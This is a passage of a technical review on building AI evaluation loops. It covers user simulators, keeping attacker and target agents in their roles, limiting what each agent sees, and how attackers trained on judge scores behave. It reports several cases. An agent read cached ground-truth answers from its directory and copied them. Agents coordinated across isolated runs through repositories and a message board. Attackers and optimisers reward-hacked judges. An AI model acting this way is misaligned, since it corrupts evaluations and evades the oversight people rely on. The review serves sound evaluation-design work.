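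Differences in counting can't explain everything, though. Barres and colleagues had annotators review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer:

| Domain | Conversations reviewed | With critical errors | With benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

The paper's table lists three critical errors in telecom, although there were none according to the caption. The paper attributes the low telecom error rate to the phone tools, which limit what a customer can plausibly do. In UserProxyBench, by contrast, telecom was the worst domain, with fidelity failures in about 45% of conversations across the seven simulators.

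The choice of simulator explains part of this, since the telecom failure rate ranged from 22% for Gemma 31B to 75% for Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 26% of telecom, 26% of airline and 22% of retail conversations. Barres and colleagues used the larger GPT-4.1, and their annotators found errors in 16%, 47% and 40% respectively. A smaller model is unlikely to make so many fewer errors in airline and retail, so the two sets of graders probably applied different standards, perhaps to different versions of the tasks. Error rates from separate audits are therefore a poor way to choose between simulators or domains.

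The automatic grader in UserProxyBench, Claude, may be too lenient. Jain and Sandhu compared the simulated customers' tool calls in 658 telecom conversations with the calls that the tasks required. At least one required call was missing in 54 conversations, but Claude had passed the simulator on every criterion in 23 of those. Some customers may have skipped a step because the agent never asked for it, but the result suggests that Claude overlooked some real failures. Only one person, one of the two researchers, checked the criteria and verdicts.

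### Comparisons with human users

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer. Two teams tested this by replacing the simulator with people.

In January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues published a comparison on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate five times with a simulated user, also GPT-4o, and took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with an average of 50% with the simulated user.

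The averages are close partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. On tasks the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans, while on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The researchers summarised these gaps as a calibration error, Σ *w*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|, where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. The error was 15.1 points for the American participants.

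Some of that error may come from the study's design. The researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task that failed in all five runs would probably succeed occasionally in new runs with the same simulator. When the researchers reran the tasks with a simulator told to be less polite, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but some tasks would have changed level by chance. Running the original simulator five more times would show how much of the 15.1-point error remains.

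Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, because the simulated success rates are the same for everyone. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated rate can match both.

The second comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), was larger. In it, 451 people worked through all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users, which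 the researchers attribute to the models' weak instruction-following rather than realism.

Zhou and colleagues call simulated customers an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, stay polite and rarely push back. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 15% of people's. Premature disclosure had only a small effect in UserProxyBench, so it is unlikely to explain most of a 14-point gap, at least with a strong agent. The user's accuracy may matter more. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators.

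The human baseline is open to question, because the participants were playing customers from a written card, and someone who misreads a card isn't quite like a customer who knows what they bought. A simulator that follows the card more exactly may measure the agent's skill better but predict its success with the public less well. The reward also differs from people's opinions of the service. In the March study, participants judged 33% of the conversations with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those with a reward of 0 to be successes.

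Better prompting doesn't reliably make simulated users behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its words that fell in the first two messages dropped from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But the share of messages in which it sounded uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its calibration error rose from .18 to .29. Editing a simulator's prompt to fix one habit can make others worse, so those need to be measured again.

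### How J-tau chose its simulator

Yano, Hirako and colleagues adapted tau-bench to Japanese in *J-tau* (October 2026). To choose a user simulator, they compared several recent models on how natural their Japanese was and how consistently they followed instructions. They chose GLM-5.2-FP8 because it distorted the evaluation results least. They discard a trial if the simulator returns an empty or malformed message, but count it as a failure if the agent does.

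That rule catches broken output but misses fluent simulated customers who ask for the wrong thing. To find those errors, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed each failed trial to the agent, the simulator or the evaluation software. When GLM-5.2-FP8 also served as the agent, it attributed 36 failures in the 342 retail trials to the simulator and 23 to the agent. With a Qwen3.5 model as the agent, it attributed 16 failures to the simulator and 29 to the agent.

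Excluding the trials that failed because of the simulator reverses the retail ranking of Qwen and GLM. Qwen had the higher published score, 85.1% against 81.6%, but GLM leads by 91.2% to 89.3% when those trials are left out. Neither ranking is secure, because both gaps are small, a model judged which failures the simulator caused, and the calculation ignores simulator errors in successful trials. Still, the best available simulator caused about one in ten of GLM's retail trials to fail.

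### What to record about a simulator

A test designer should record the exact model that played the customer, its prompt and tools, the settings that took effect, and whether the same model also played the agent. Jain and Sandhu ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking because their software didn't pass that setting on, so their result may not hold with thinking turned on.

The simulated customer's instructions need to specify what the customer knows, when it may reveal each fact, and which outcomes it may accept. Without those rules, a reviewer can't tell premature disclosure from ordinary conversation. The reviewer should check successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose the agent issues the correct refund in 80 of 100 runs, but in 20 of those 80 the customer gave the order number unprompted. All 80 runs show that the agent can process a refund, but only 60 show that it can also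 get the order number from a customer.

Evaluators should list failures by kind and give the number of conversations affected, because a single fidelity score can hide very different faults. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria on disclosure, Qwen rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Qwen mostly disclosed information too soon, whereas Gemma 26B sometimes claimed to have changed a phone setting when it hadn't. If a model checks for failures, evaluators should also report how often people agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

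The designer should also repeat at least part of the test with a second simulator and report both scores. If the result is meant to apply to real customers, the test has to include some of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting a smaller set of human conversations that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

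## Keeping agents in their roles

A builder can counter role drift in how the software stores the conversation, in the prompts, during the conversation, and just before a message reaches the other agent. The later remedies cost more and interfere more with the test, so it makes sense to start with how the conversation is stored.

### A separate copy of the history for each agent

Luo and Laban's SPASM system prevents misleading speaker labels with egocentric context projection. It keeps one log with each speaker's real name. Before an agent writes, SPASM copies the log for that agent and labels the agent's own messages SELF and its partner's messages PARTNER.

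In symbols, the log after *t* messages is *H*ₜ = ((*s*₁, *c*₁), …, (*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)), where *s*ₖ is the speaker of message *k* and *c*ₖ is its content. Agent *i* receives

*C*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = ((φᵢ(*s*₁), *c*₁), …, (φᵢ(*s*ₜ), *c*ₜ)),

where φᵢ(*s*) is SELF if *s* is agent *i* and PARTNER if it isn't. The wording and order of the messages stay the same. Four messages from the refund test would look like this:

| Content of the message | Speaker in the log | Label in the attacker's copy | Label in the target's copy |
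|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a refund | Attacker | SELF | PARTNER |
| Question about the purchase date | Target | PARTNER | SELF |
| Reply that it was 45 days ago | Attacker | SELF | PARTNER |
| Refusal under the 30-day rule | Target | PARTNER | SELF |

The attacker writes next, and its copy ends with its partner's refusal. On a chat interface, SELF becomes the "assistant" label and PARTNER the "user" label. The method needs no extra model calls and allows a simple automatic check, because when two agents alternate, the next speaker's copy must end with a PARTNER message.

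Luo and Laban compared projection with ordinary concatenation, in which the client agent received a standard transcript with fixed role labels. The client played a person with a worry, and the responder played someone to talk to. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus each played both roles, in all nine pairings. In one conversation with the ordinary transcript, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked in its second message whether the responder had thought about making a budget. The typical slip in the sales conversations came much later, around the eighth turn.

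With ordinary concatenation, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair. The client model mattered most. GPT-4o-mini as the client echoed in 57% to 82% of conversations, and Qwen-Plus in 9% to 33%. With projection, the annotators found no echoing in any pair.

Luo and Laban's judge model, Qwen-max, still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with projection. If the annotators were right, all of these were false alarms. With DeepSeek as the client and GPT-4o-mini as the responder, the share the judge flagged rose from 4% to 7%, while the share the annotators flagged fell from 12% to zero. A team that relied on the judge alone would have concluded that projection made this pair worse.

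The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the human check. According to the text, annotators read every conversation with projection and a sample of 50 per pair with ordinary concatenation. According to the caption of the results table, they validated only the conversations that the judge had flagged. The caption can't be right for ordinary concatenation, because the human rate is higher than the judge's in eight of the nine pairs. It could be right for projection, in which case any echoing that the judge missed would go uncounted. The judge probably missed little, since it caught 86% of the echoing that people found in ordinary conversations, but a finding of no echoing is stronger if annotators read every conversation.

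Projection did less to preserve the character's outlook. Luo and Laban asked each client about the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They asked these three questions before the conversation and again at intervals during it, without adding the answers to the history. They measured drift as 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)), where *A*₀ and *A*ₜ are the first and later answers and *E* turns a text into a vector. A result of 0 means the two vectors point the same way.

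Projection reduced drift on the first two questions for all three models, by 0.024 to 0.042. On the motivation question, it reduced drift by 0.031 for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.008 for Qwen-Plus and 0.006 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46). An attacker's objective resembles a motivation more than a way of coping with stress, so correct labels may stop an attacker from speaking as the shop but fail to keep it pursuing the refund.

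Correct labels are necessary but not enough, as the echoing in the sales conversations showed.

### Clearer prompts and declared roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested three versions of the role prompt. The minimal version only named the role. The behavioural version also described what someone in that role would do, such as look for the best-value room. The "identity boundary" version added a statement that the customer agent was not responsible for the hotel's success, revenue or occupancy.

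Gemini 2.5 Flash kept echoing at a high rate whichever version it received. The OpenAI models gave mixed results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but not eliminate it, and they compare it to hallucination, a model weakness that instructions can't remove.

The experiment may underestimate what a good prompt can do, because all three versions shared the same remaining instructions. In the hotel setting, those instructions told the customer agent that its score measured "the commission you will receive", although customers don't normally receive commission. They also said the agent was booking on behalf of a human, while the identity-boundary version, the most explicit of the three, said it was booking for itself. That prompt therefore contradicted itself on the point it was meant to clarify. A better prompt probably won't be enough to keep Gemini 2.5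 Flash in its role, but a builder can easily remove such contradictions before trying anything else. In the refund test, the attacker's prompt should say who the customer is, what they want, and what they do after a refusal, and nothing in it should sound like advice to shop staff.

Making the agent state its role in every reply worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role followed by the message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

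A plausible reason is that a language model writes in order, so its role statement is the most recent text when it begins the message. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also left out the Gemini 2.5 models, which had trouble combining tools with structured output, so they never tried the remedy on the model that echoed most. Some of the models they did test, such as GPT-5, had low echoing rates even without the remedy. The 9% is therefore not comparable with the 70% at the top of the study's range.

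Maliha and colleagues report a smaller gain from a similar idea. They added a role field to every message as one of the baselines for ATC, their method for checking messages. In a team of twelve agents, the share of turns that a judge considered in role rose from 67.4% to 72.6%. The other study marks a whole sales conversation as echoing after one slip, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the smaller gain is a reason not to expect 9% everywhere.

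A role field adds a few words to each reply. In an adversarial test, it also carries two risks that don't arise in a hotel booking. An attacker that must write "customer seeking a refund against the rules" before each message might refuse more often. And if the software fails to separate this field from the message, the target will see the attacker's purpose.

### What to put in a reminder, and when to send it

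When role instructions are repeated during a conversation, the way the software delivers them matters. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried an "identity refresh" in which, every few turns, the software added the role instruction to the end of the agent's own last message in the history. Agents then copied the pattern in their new messages. In one conversation, the reminder reached the other party without correcting the role. The customer agent told the hotel that its booking was confirmed, asked whether it could help with anything else, and ended with a heading about reasserting its identity and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

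Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, avoided this by sending the reminder as a separate message that only the drifting agent saw. The software inserted it before one reply and then removed it, so it never entered the transcript.

The researchers ran 1,200 conversations in which a student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B took turns as the student, with either strong or moderate symptoms, and DeepSeek always played the friend. Each conversation had 28 messages. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, from 0 to 3 each, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The total could range from 0 to 54, and a falling score meant the student was showing fewer of its assigned symptoms.

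The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first was a fixed two-sentence request to remember the persona in the system prompt. The second repeated the whole persona prompt, about 160 words. For the third, a separate monitor model read the persona, the last four messages and a table of the 18 ratings, and wrote two to four sentences about the behaviour that had changed. The software sent the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule, after messages 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. It sent the third kind only when the score had moved that far.

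| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviour, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

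The reminders all slowed the decline without stopping it. The 87% applies only to the period after message 8, when reminders could first have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and 19.9 without reminders, so the instructions reduced the decline by about 61%. Without reminders, the score had already fallen by about 8 points by message 8. An earlier first reminder might therefore help more than extra ones later, though the study didn't test this.

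Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no reliable advantage over the fixed schedule. The median conversation also received more fixed-text reminders, four or five instead of three. The trigger was probably too sensitive. An undisturbed student lost about 8 points between the first two ratings, nearly twice the threshold, so most conversations would have set it off almost at once. Detecting drift this way also requires up to 24 extra ratings per 28-message conversation, while a fixed schedule requires none.

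More frequent reminders helped little. In separate runs, Leins and colleagues sent the fixed texts five times instead of three. The total decline shrank from 16.0 to 14.4 points with the short reminder, and from 13.1 to 12.7 with the full persona. Under the original schedule, the score held roughly steady in segments that followed a reminder and dropped by about 5 points in the others. This difference overstates the effect of each reminder, because part of that effect was recovering points the agent had just lost.

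The specific instructions gave the most promising result, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The monitor received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that later determined the score, so the student may have learned to display those symptoms on request without becoming a more faithful character. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that the target was the agent's own behaviour in the first four messages, so a character that started badly would stay that way. Nobody knows how much the score should fall in a natural conversation, since a real student who has described a chaotic lesson may well be calm when the topic changes to lunch.

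For most loops, repeating the full role prompt on a fixed schedule is a sensible first choice because it needs no monitor. In the refund test, the software could show the attacker its instructions again before every fourth reply. A monitor could give more useful reminders. For example, if the attacker has thanked the shop twice, the monitor could point out that it has stopped asking for the refund. But a monitor that can see the shop's internal notes may reveal them to the attacker in its advice.

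### Checking each message before it enters the conversation

An agent can ignore reminders about its role. In ATC, Maliha and colleagues instead put a checker between the agents. Each agent has a role contract that lists what it must and must not do, and the checker ensures that a message breaking its sender's contract never reaches the shared history unchanged.

ATC adds two checks to the measures of out-of-role deviation and cross-role leakage from the pilot study. One, *D*ling, counts speech acts that the role doesn't permit, such as a retriever that delegates work. The other, *D*logic, counts breaches of the contract. The total, called role-drift energy, is

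*E* = *D*out + *D*leak + 0.5 *D*ling + 0.75 *D*logic.

The software then looks for a nearby version of the message that stays within the role. If *z* is the vector for the original message, the target is the vector *z*′ in the agent's own region that minimises

‖*z*′ − *z*‖² + λ‖*Qz*′‖²,

where *Q* again projects onto the space of the other roles. The first term keeps the correction close to the original, and the second discourages overlap with other agents' work.

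Suppose, for example, that a verifier's message has one part specific to verifiers, one part specific to planners, and one part common to both, such as weighing evidence. If the three parts point in perpendicular directions, the formula keeps the first, removes the second, and divides the shared part by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.5, the value Maliha and colleagues chose, two-thirds of the shared part remains. When they raised λ to 2, task success fell from 76.4% to 73.6%, probably because the correction then removed too much legitimate reasoning.

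Finally, a model rewrites the message. A closed chat model can't take a target vector as input, so it is instead asked to revise the text within the role's rules. In one example, an executor, the agent that carries out actions, said it would mark a request as approved in the shared memory. The rewritten message said the executor could respond only after the memory writer had updated the record and the verifier had confirmed the approval.

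The hardest test used twelve agents from at least five model families on EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows with permissions and approvals:

| Method | Tasks completed | Turns judged in role |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| Role field in every message | 62.9% | 72.6% |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 78.2% |
| ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% |

ATC also did best when the researchers deliberately asked one agent to do another's job, completing 70.8% of those tasks, compared with 57.9% for the fixed workflow and 42.5% for prompts alone.

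The task scores are the best evidence for ATC because the method doesn't optimise them directly. It does optimise role-drift energy, so the reported fall in that measure from 0.41 to 0.11 shows little more than that the optimisation worked. When Maliha and colleagues removed the rewriting step, the agents still completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 59.2% for prompts alone. This gap is hard to explain, because a system that scores messages without changing them should do no better than prompts alone. Something else in that variant must have altered the conversation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rewriting.

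The reported resource use is also puzzling. ATC made 15.2 model calls and took 32.4 seconds per task, compared with 12.4 calls and 24.3 seconds for prompts alone. With twelve agents, that is about one call each, too few for the long interaction in which drift is supposed to build up. The paper also reports 116,000 generated tokens (word fragments) per task with prompts alone, but a limit of 512 per turn. Twelve or thirteen calls can't produce that many unless the count includes text that the models read. Builders would get a more reliable estimate of a checker's overhead by measuring it in their own loop than by using these figures.

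Rewriting doesn't guarantee a good message either. Maliha and colleagues prove that the corrected vector scores at least as well on the formula above as a plain projection onto the role, but not that the rewritten text has lower role-drift energy. ATC therefore scores the text again, but the published algorithm then releases the message whatever the new score is. A test that must block bad messages would need an extra rule for those that fail twice, such as ending the run and marking it void.

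### When the agent is an attacker

None of these experiments included an attacker, a target and a judge. Their agents played people seeking support, buyers and sellers, a student chatting with a friend, and members of office teams. In most of those conversations, an agent in role is trying to get along with its partner. An attacker has to keep pursuing something its partner refuses, and the model playing the attacker may have been trained not to ask for it. Correct history labels should carry over to evaluation loops, because they only mark which words are the model's own, but the rates reported for the other remedies may not.

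A role checker could also mistake an attack for drift. Suppose the attacker in the refund test pretends to be a manager from another branch and says that "we" always make an exception for headphones. An echoing detector is meant to catch a customer speaking as shop staff, and ATC would probably count it as cross-role leakage, but a dishonest customer might try the same tactic. The attacker's contract would have to allow impersonation, and the checker would then need to distinguish an attacker that pretends to be staff from one that has started to act like staff. The difference is whether the attacker is still trying to get the refund, which a single message may not show.

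A checker's errors add up over a conversation, as a simulator's do. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of good messages, about 18% of conversations with ten good attacker messages will contain at least one unnecessary rewrite. In Luo and Laban's experiment, the judge read whole conversations and flagged up to 24% of those in which people found nothing wrong.

Unnecessary rewrites do more harm in an adversarial test than in an office team, because the attacker's choice of messages is part of what the test measures. The attack success rate is Σ *p*(*a*)*s*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of attempts that use approach *a* and *s*(*a*) is how often that approach works on the target. A remedy for drift should remove messages that aren't attacks, but a rewriting step can also change how often the attacker uses each approach, and so change the success rate.

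Suppose the attacker makes 100 attempts to get a refund from the target. Thirty are friendly approaches, and 12 of those succeed. The other 70 are blunt demands, and 7 of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 19%. A checker then mistakes the friendliness for drift and has a model rewrite the 30 friendly approaches as blunt demands. If these succeed as often as the original demands, the overall rate falls to 10%, and the target looks almost twice as safe even though it hasn't changed.

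Asking the attacker for a new message is less intrusive than rewriting the old one, because the attacker still writes every message that reaches the target. It does change the mix of messages, since the checker may reject friendly ones more often. Reminders have a similar but milder effect, because an attacker that is repeatedly reminded of its objective may state it more directly.

A builder can measure these side effects with a small trial before the main test. The software runs the same attacker against the same target with and without the remedy, and saves each original message next to any replacement. Someone who doesn't know which runs had the remedy then labels a sample by whether the attacker was still pursuing its objective and which approach it used. If the remedy works, the share of void runs falls while the mix of approaches in the remaining runs stays about the same. If the mix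 also changes, the remedy has altered how the attacker behaves, so the success rates with and without it aren't directly comparable.

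## Deciding what the attacker and the target may see

Keeping agents in their roles doesn't help much if one of them can read another's instructions. Before the first run, the designer has to decide what information each agent will receive. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PerspectiveGap*, use a "need-only" rule, which gives each agent exactly the information it needs to do its job. For an adversarial test like the refund test, the rule leads to roughly these permissions:

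| | Objective | Attacker's plan | Rubric | Judge's scores | Hidden answers or tests | Records of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the test is about an attacker that learns from scores | No | No, unless the test is about an attacker with experience |
| Target | No | No | No | No | Only private notes it would have in real use | No |
| Judge | Yes | No | Yes | No earlier scores or scores from other judges | Yes, if the verdict depends on them | No |

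The attacker needs its objective and its own plan, but not the rubric. In the refund test, the objective is to get the money back, while the rubric might count a run as a success if the service agent confirms a refund. An attacker that has seen the rubric can try to get the confirmation without the money.

The answer to hide from the attacker is the shop's internal note on when staff may override the 30-day limit, which a real customer can't read. A clever customer might get the service agent to reveal it, so if the attacker does the same, that is a finding about the target, not a leak. Records of other runs would let the attacker reuse whatever worked before. Some designers may want that, since real fraudsters share tricks, but the success rate then applies to an experienced attacker, and the attempts are no longer independent.

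The target should have what it would have in the shop: the policy, the tools, the internal note and the conversation. It could use the attacker's objective or plan to identify which request to refuse, and the rubric and scores to look safe, for example by refusing in the exact words that earn the lowest score. Keeping the answers hidden matters most in non-adversarial tests, where a target that can read the correct outcome can copy it without dealing with the customer. Records of other runs could show the target an attack before it arrives.

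### How information gets past the design

Context leaks most directly through a shared conversation history, because private text in the log can end up in the wrong agent's copy. Attackers that reason before they write add to the risk. The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, produces a thinking trace as well as a prompt. A loop with such an attacker has to remove the trace before sending the message to the target.

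Shared memory can carry information between runs. If the attacker in run 12 saves a note that the manager story worked, and the attacker in run 13 reads it, the second attacker starts with an answer it should have had to find.

Files that an agent can open are easy to overlook as a source of leaks because nobody sends them to the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that listed the contents of its skill directory and found cached result files. It read the expected answer for its current case and copied it word for word. The exploit was repeatable, and the agent referred to the "ground truth expectation" in its recorded reasoning. Telling an agent not to look is a weak defence, so it is better to store the answers where the agent has no permission to read them.

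A shared workspace can connect runs that were supposed to be separate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents that should have worked in isolation during a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

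Even a small leak between runs can greatly change the result. Suppose each refund attacker has a 5% chance of discovering a trick that always works, and 100 attackers run one after another. If the runs are separate, about 5 succeed. If the first attacker to find the trick leaves a note that all later attackers read, the expected number of successes against the same target is 100 − Σ 0.95ᵏ, summed over *k* from 1 to 100, or about 81.

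### When a model writes the other agents' prompts

Information can also leak through an orchestrator, a model that divides a job among other agents and writes their prompts. PerspectiveGap, published in June 2026, tests how well models do this. Each of its 110 scenarios gives the model 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 shuffled fragments of information. The model lists the fragments each role should receive in one task and writes the roles' prompts in the other.

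Every scenario also includes some advice on writing prompts, such as how to name tags, as a distractor. The advice may help the orchestrator, but no other agent needs it.

An ordinary program scores both tasks. It compares the lists with a reference answer and searches the written prompts for the words and short phrases that distinguish each fragment from the others. A required fragment counts as present if at least 70% of this distinctive text appears, and a fragment that belongs elsewhere counts as leaked if at least 30% appears. The program agreed with human labels on 712 of 716 samples. A response passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0% of the time.

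The program records one leak each time a role receives a fragment that it doesn't need. Overall leakage is the average number of leaks per response, written as a percentage, so a response with five leaks scores 500%. Distractor leakage counts only the distractor's leaks. Across all models, overall leakage on the list task averaged 217.9%, or slightly more than two leaks per response.

GPT-5.5 had 2.3% distractor leakage and 49.1% overall leakage on the same task. Each model answered every scenario twice, so this amounts to about 5 distractor leaks and 108 total leaks over 220 responses. In the other 103 leaks, GPT-5.5 gave a role a fragment that only some other role needed. Part of the gap arises because each scenario has only one distractor and many other fragments that could leak. The distractor is also easier to recognise, since it is about writing prompts while everything else is about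 the job. GPT-5.5 could usually tell when no role needed a fragment, but it was less reliable at working out which role needed the useful ones.

About 96% of the fragments that GPT-5.5 handed out went to a role that needed them, so the 49.1% doesn't mean that half the information leaked.

For an evaluator, the kind of leak matters more than the total. Sun and colleagues describe a software team whose reviewer holds private tests. If the orchestrator also gives those tests to the coder, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Leaking advice about tags does far less damage. Claude Fable 5 had 38.2% distractor leakage and 39.5% overall leakage, or about 84 leaks of the distractor and only 3 of anything else. It therefore kept the roles' information apart much better than GPT-5.5 did, although its pass rate was only 31.4%. Low leakage can also come from telling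 the agents too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 24.5% overall leakage, but it left out more than a third of the information the roles needed.

When GPT-5.5 wrote full prompts, it put 99% of the fragments it included in the right place. That figure may leave out serious leaks, because the program ignores any leak of less than 30% of a fragment's distinctive text. In the refund test, the words "not entitled to a refund" could be a small part of the attacker's instructions and still give the target everything it needs.

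Sun and colleagues wrote the benchmark's reference answers themselves and didn't measure whether outsiders agreed with them. For example, in one scenario a dispatcher receives reports from the other agents but isn't supposed to receive the rule on what the reports should contain, and some designers would surely give it that rule. The benchmark also scores the prompts without running the agents, so it can't show how often a coder with access to the private tests would exploit them.

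Extra planning by the orchestrator doesn't reliably prevent leakage. Sun and colleagues asked three smaller models to write down who needed what before writing the prompts. Distractor leakage fell from 42.7% to 0.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but rose from 17.3% to 40.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the pass rate didn't improve for any of the three. A loop with three roles needs only three prompts, so a person can write them, or at least read them before the run. That person should also check for prohibitions that give something away. For example, an instruction not to fall for the attacker's tricks reveals to the target that there is an attacker.

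### Leakage from one task to the next

Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, measured how often agents carry private information from one task into another. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has 900 tasks in software and data engineering, 228 of which test for this kind of leakage. A team of agents works on Task A, which contains private identifiers, and then on Task B in the same session. A program searches the output of Task B for those identifiers. The score is

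leakage = (private identifiers from Task A found in Task B) / (private identifiers in Task A).

Information that the agents have permission to share doesn't count. The average was 2.6% for GPT-4.1 mini, 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 4.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B and 4.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the differences between models was statistically significant.

Leakage was much less even across tasks than these averages suggest. With each model, at least three-quarters of the tasks had no leakage, while in the worst task between two-thirds and all of the identifiers appeared. Leakage also depended on how the agents were connected. With GPT-4.1 mini, it was zero when agents passed their work along a chain and 6.2% when the work branched out from one agent to several. A builder can learn more from testing a loop's actual arrangement than from comparing models' average leakage.

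The true rates are probably higher, because the program finds only exact matches, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding punctuation. An agent that paraphrases a secret scores zero, and so does one that writes nothing in Task B. When Mazumder and colleagues deliberately increased the pressure to leak, the measured rates correlated only weakly with that pressure (0.15, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.31), which may be due to chance. All four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

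### Whether the attacker should see the judge's scores

An attacker can benefit from scores if the software shows it one after each message or if a developer trains it on them between runs. In both cases, the scores provide information that a refusal alone doesn't, such as which of two refused requests came closer to success.

Training an attacker on scores can make it much more effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such an attacker began with simple prompts that the target refused at once, but it improved dramatically after a few rounds. The paper also describes reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving the intended goal, as a key challenge. In one experiment, the attacker could choose both the text the target had to produce and the prompt around it. It soon learned that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it.

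A judge model can be open to the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser, a program that revises an agent's prompt to raise its score. The optimiser found that the judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, so it changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The score rose although the explanations were no better.

Training can amplify a judge's mistakes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe an attacker built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In each round it writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates how well the target complied with its policy, from 0 to 1, and the attack's reward *r* is 1 minus that rating. The training then compares each attack with the others for the same goal:

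*A* = (*r* − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 rewards. A positive *A* makes similar attacks more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose all 12 attacks fail, but the judge gives 11 of them a reward of 0 and wrongly gives the other a reward of 1. That attack gets an *A* of about 2.4 and the other 11 get about −0.2 each, so the attacker learns most from the wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge's error doesn't show that the attacker has learned to exploit it. To show that, an evaluator would need evidence that such errors become more common as training continues.

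*Learning to Attack and Defend* limits the reward for off-target success. A judge scores the target's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the objective (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The reward is *a*(*c* + *d*)/200, so a harmful and detailed reply to the wrong request gets no reward. A separate reward for the attacker's prompt falls close to zero if the prompt departs from the objective. These rewards should discourage drift, but GPT-4.1 gives all the scores, so an attacker can still gain by learning what GPT-4.1 scores highly.

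Owiredu-Ashley instead hides the scores from the attacker, to stop it from adapting to them and to keep the test realistic. Because a conversation ends when the judges declare a success, an attacker that gets another turn could still in principle infer that it hasn't succeeded yet, though not whether it is getting closer.

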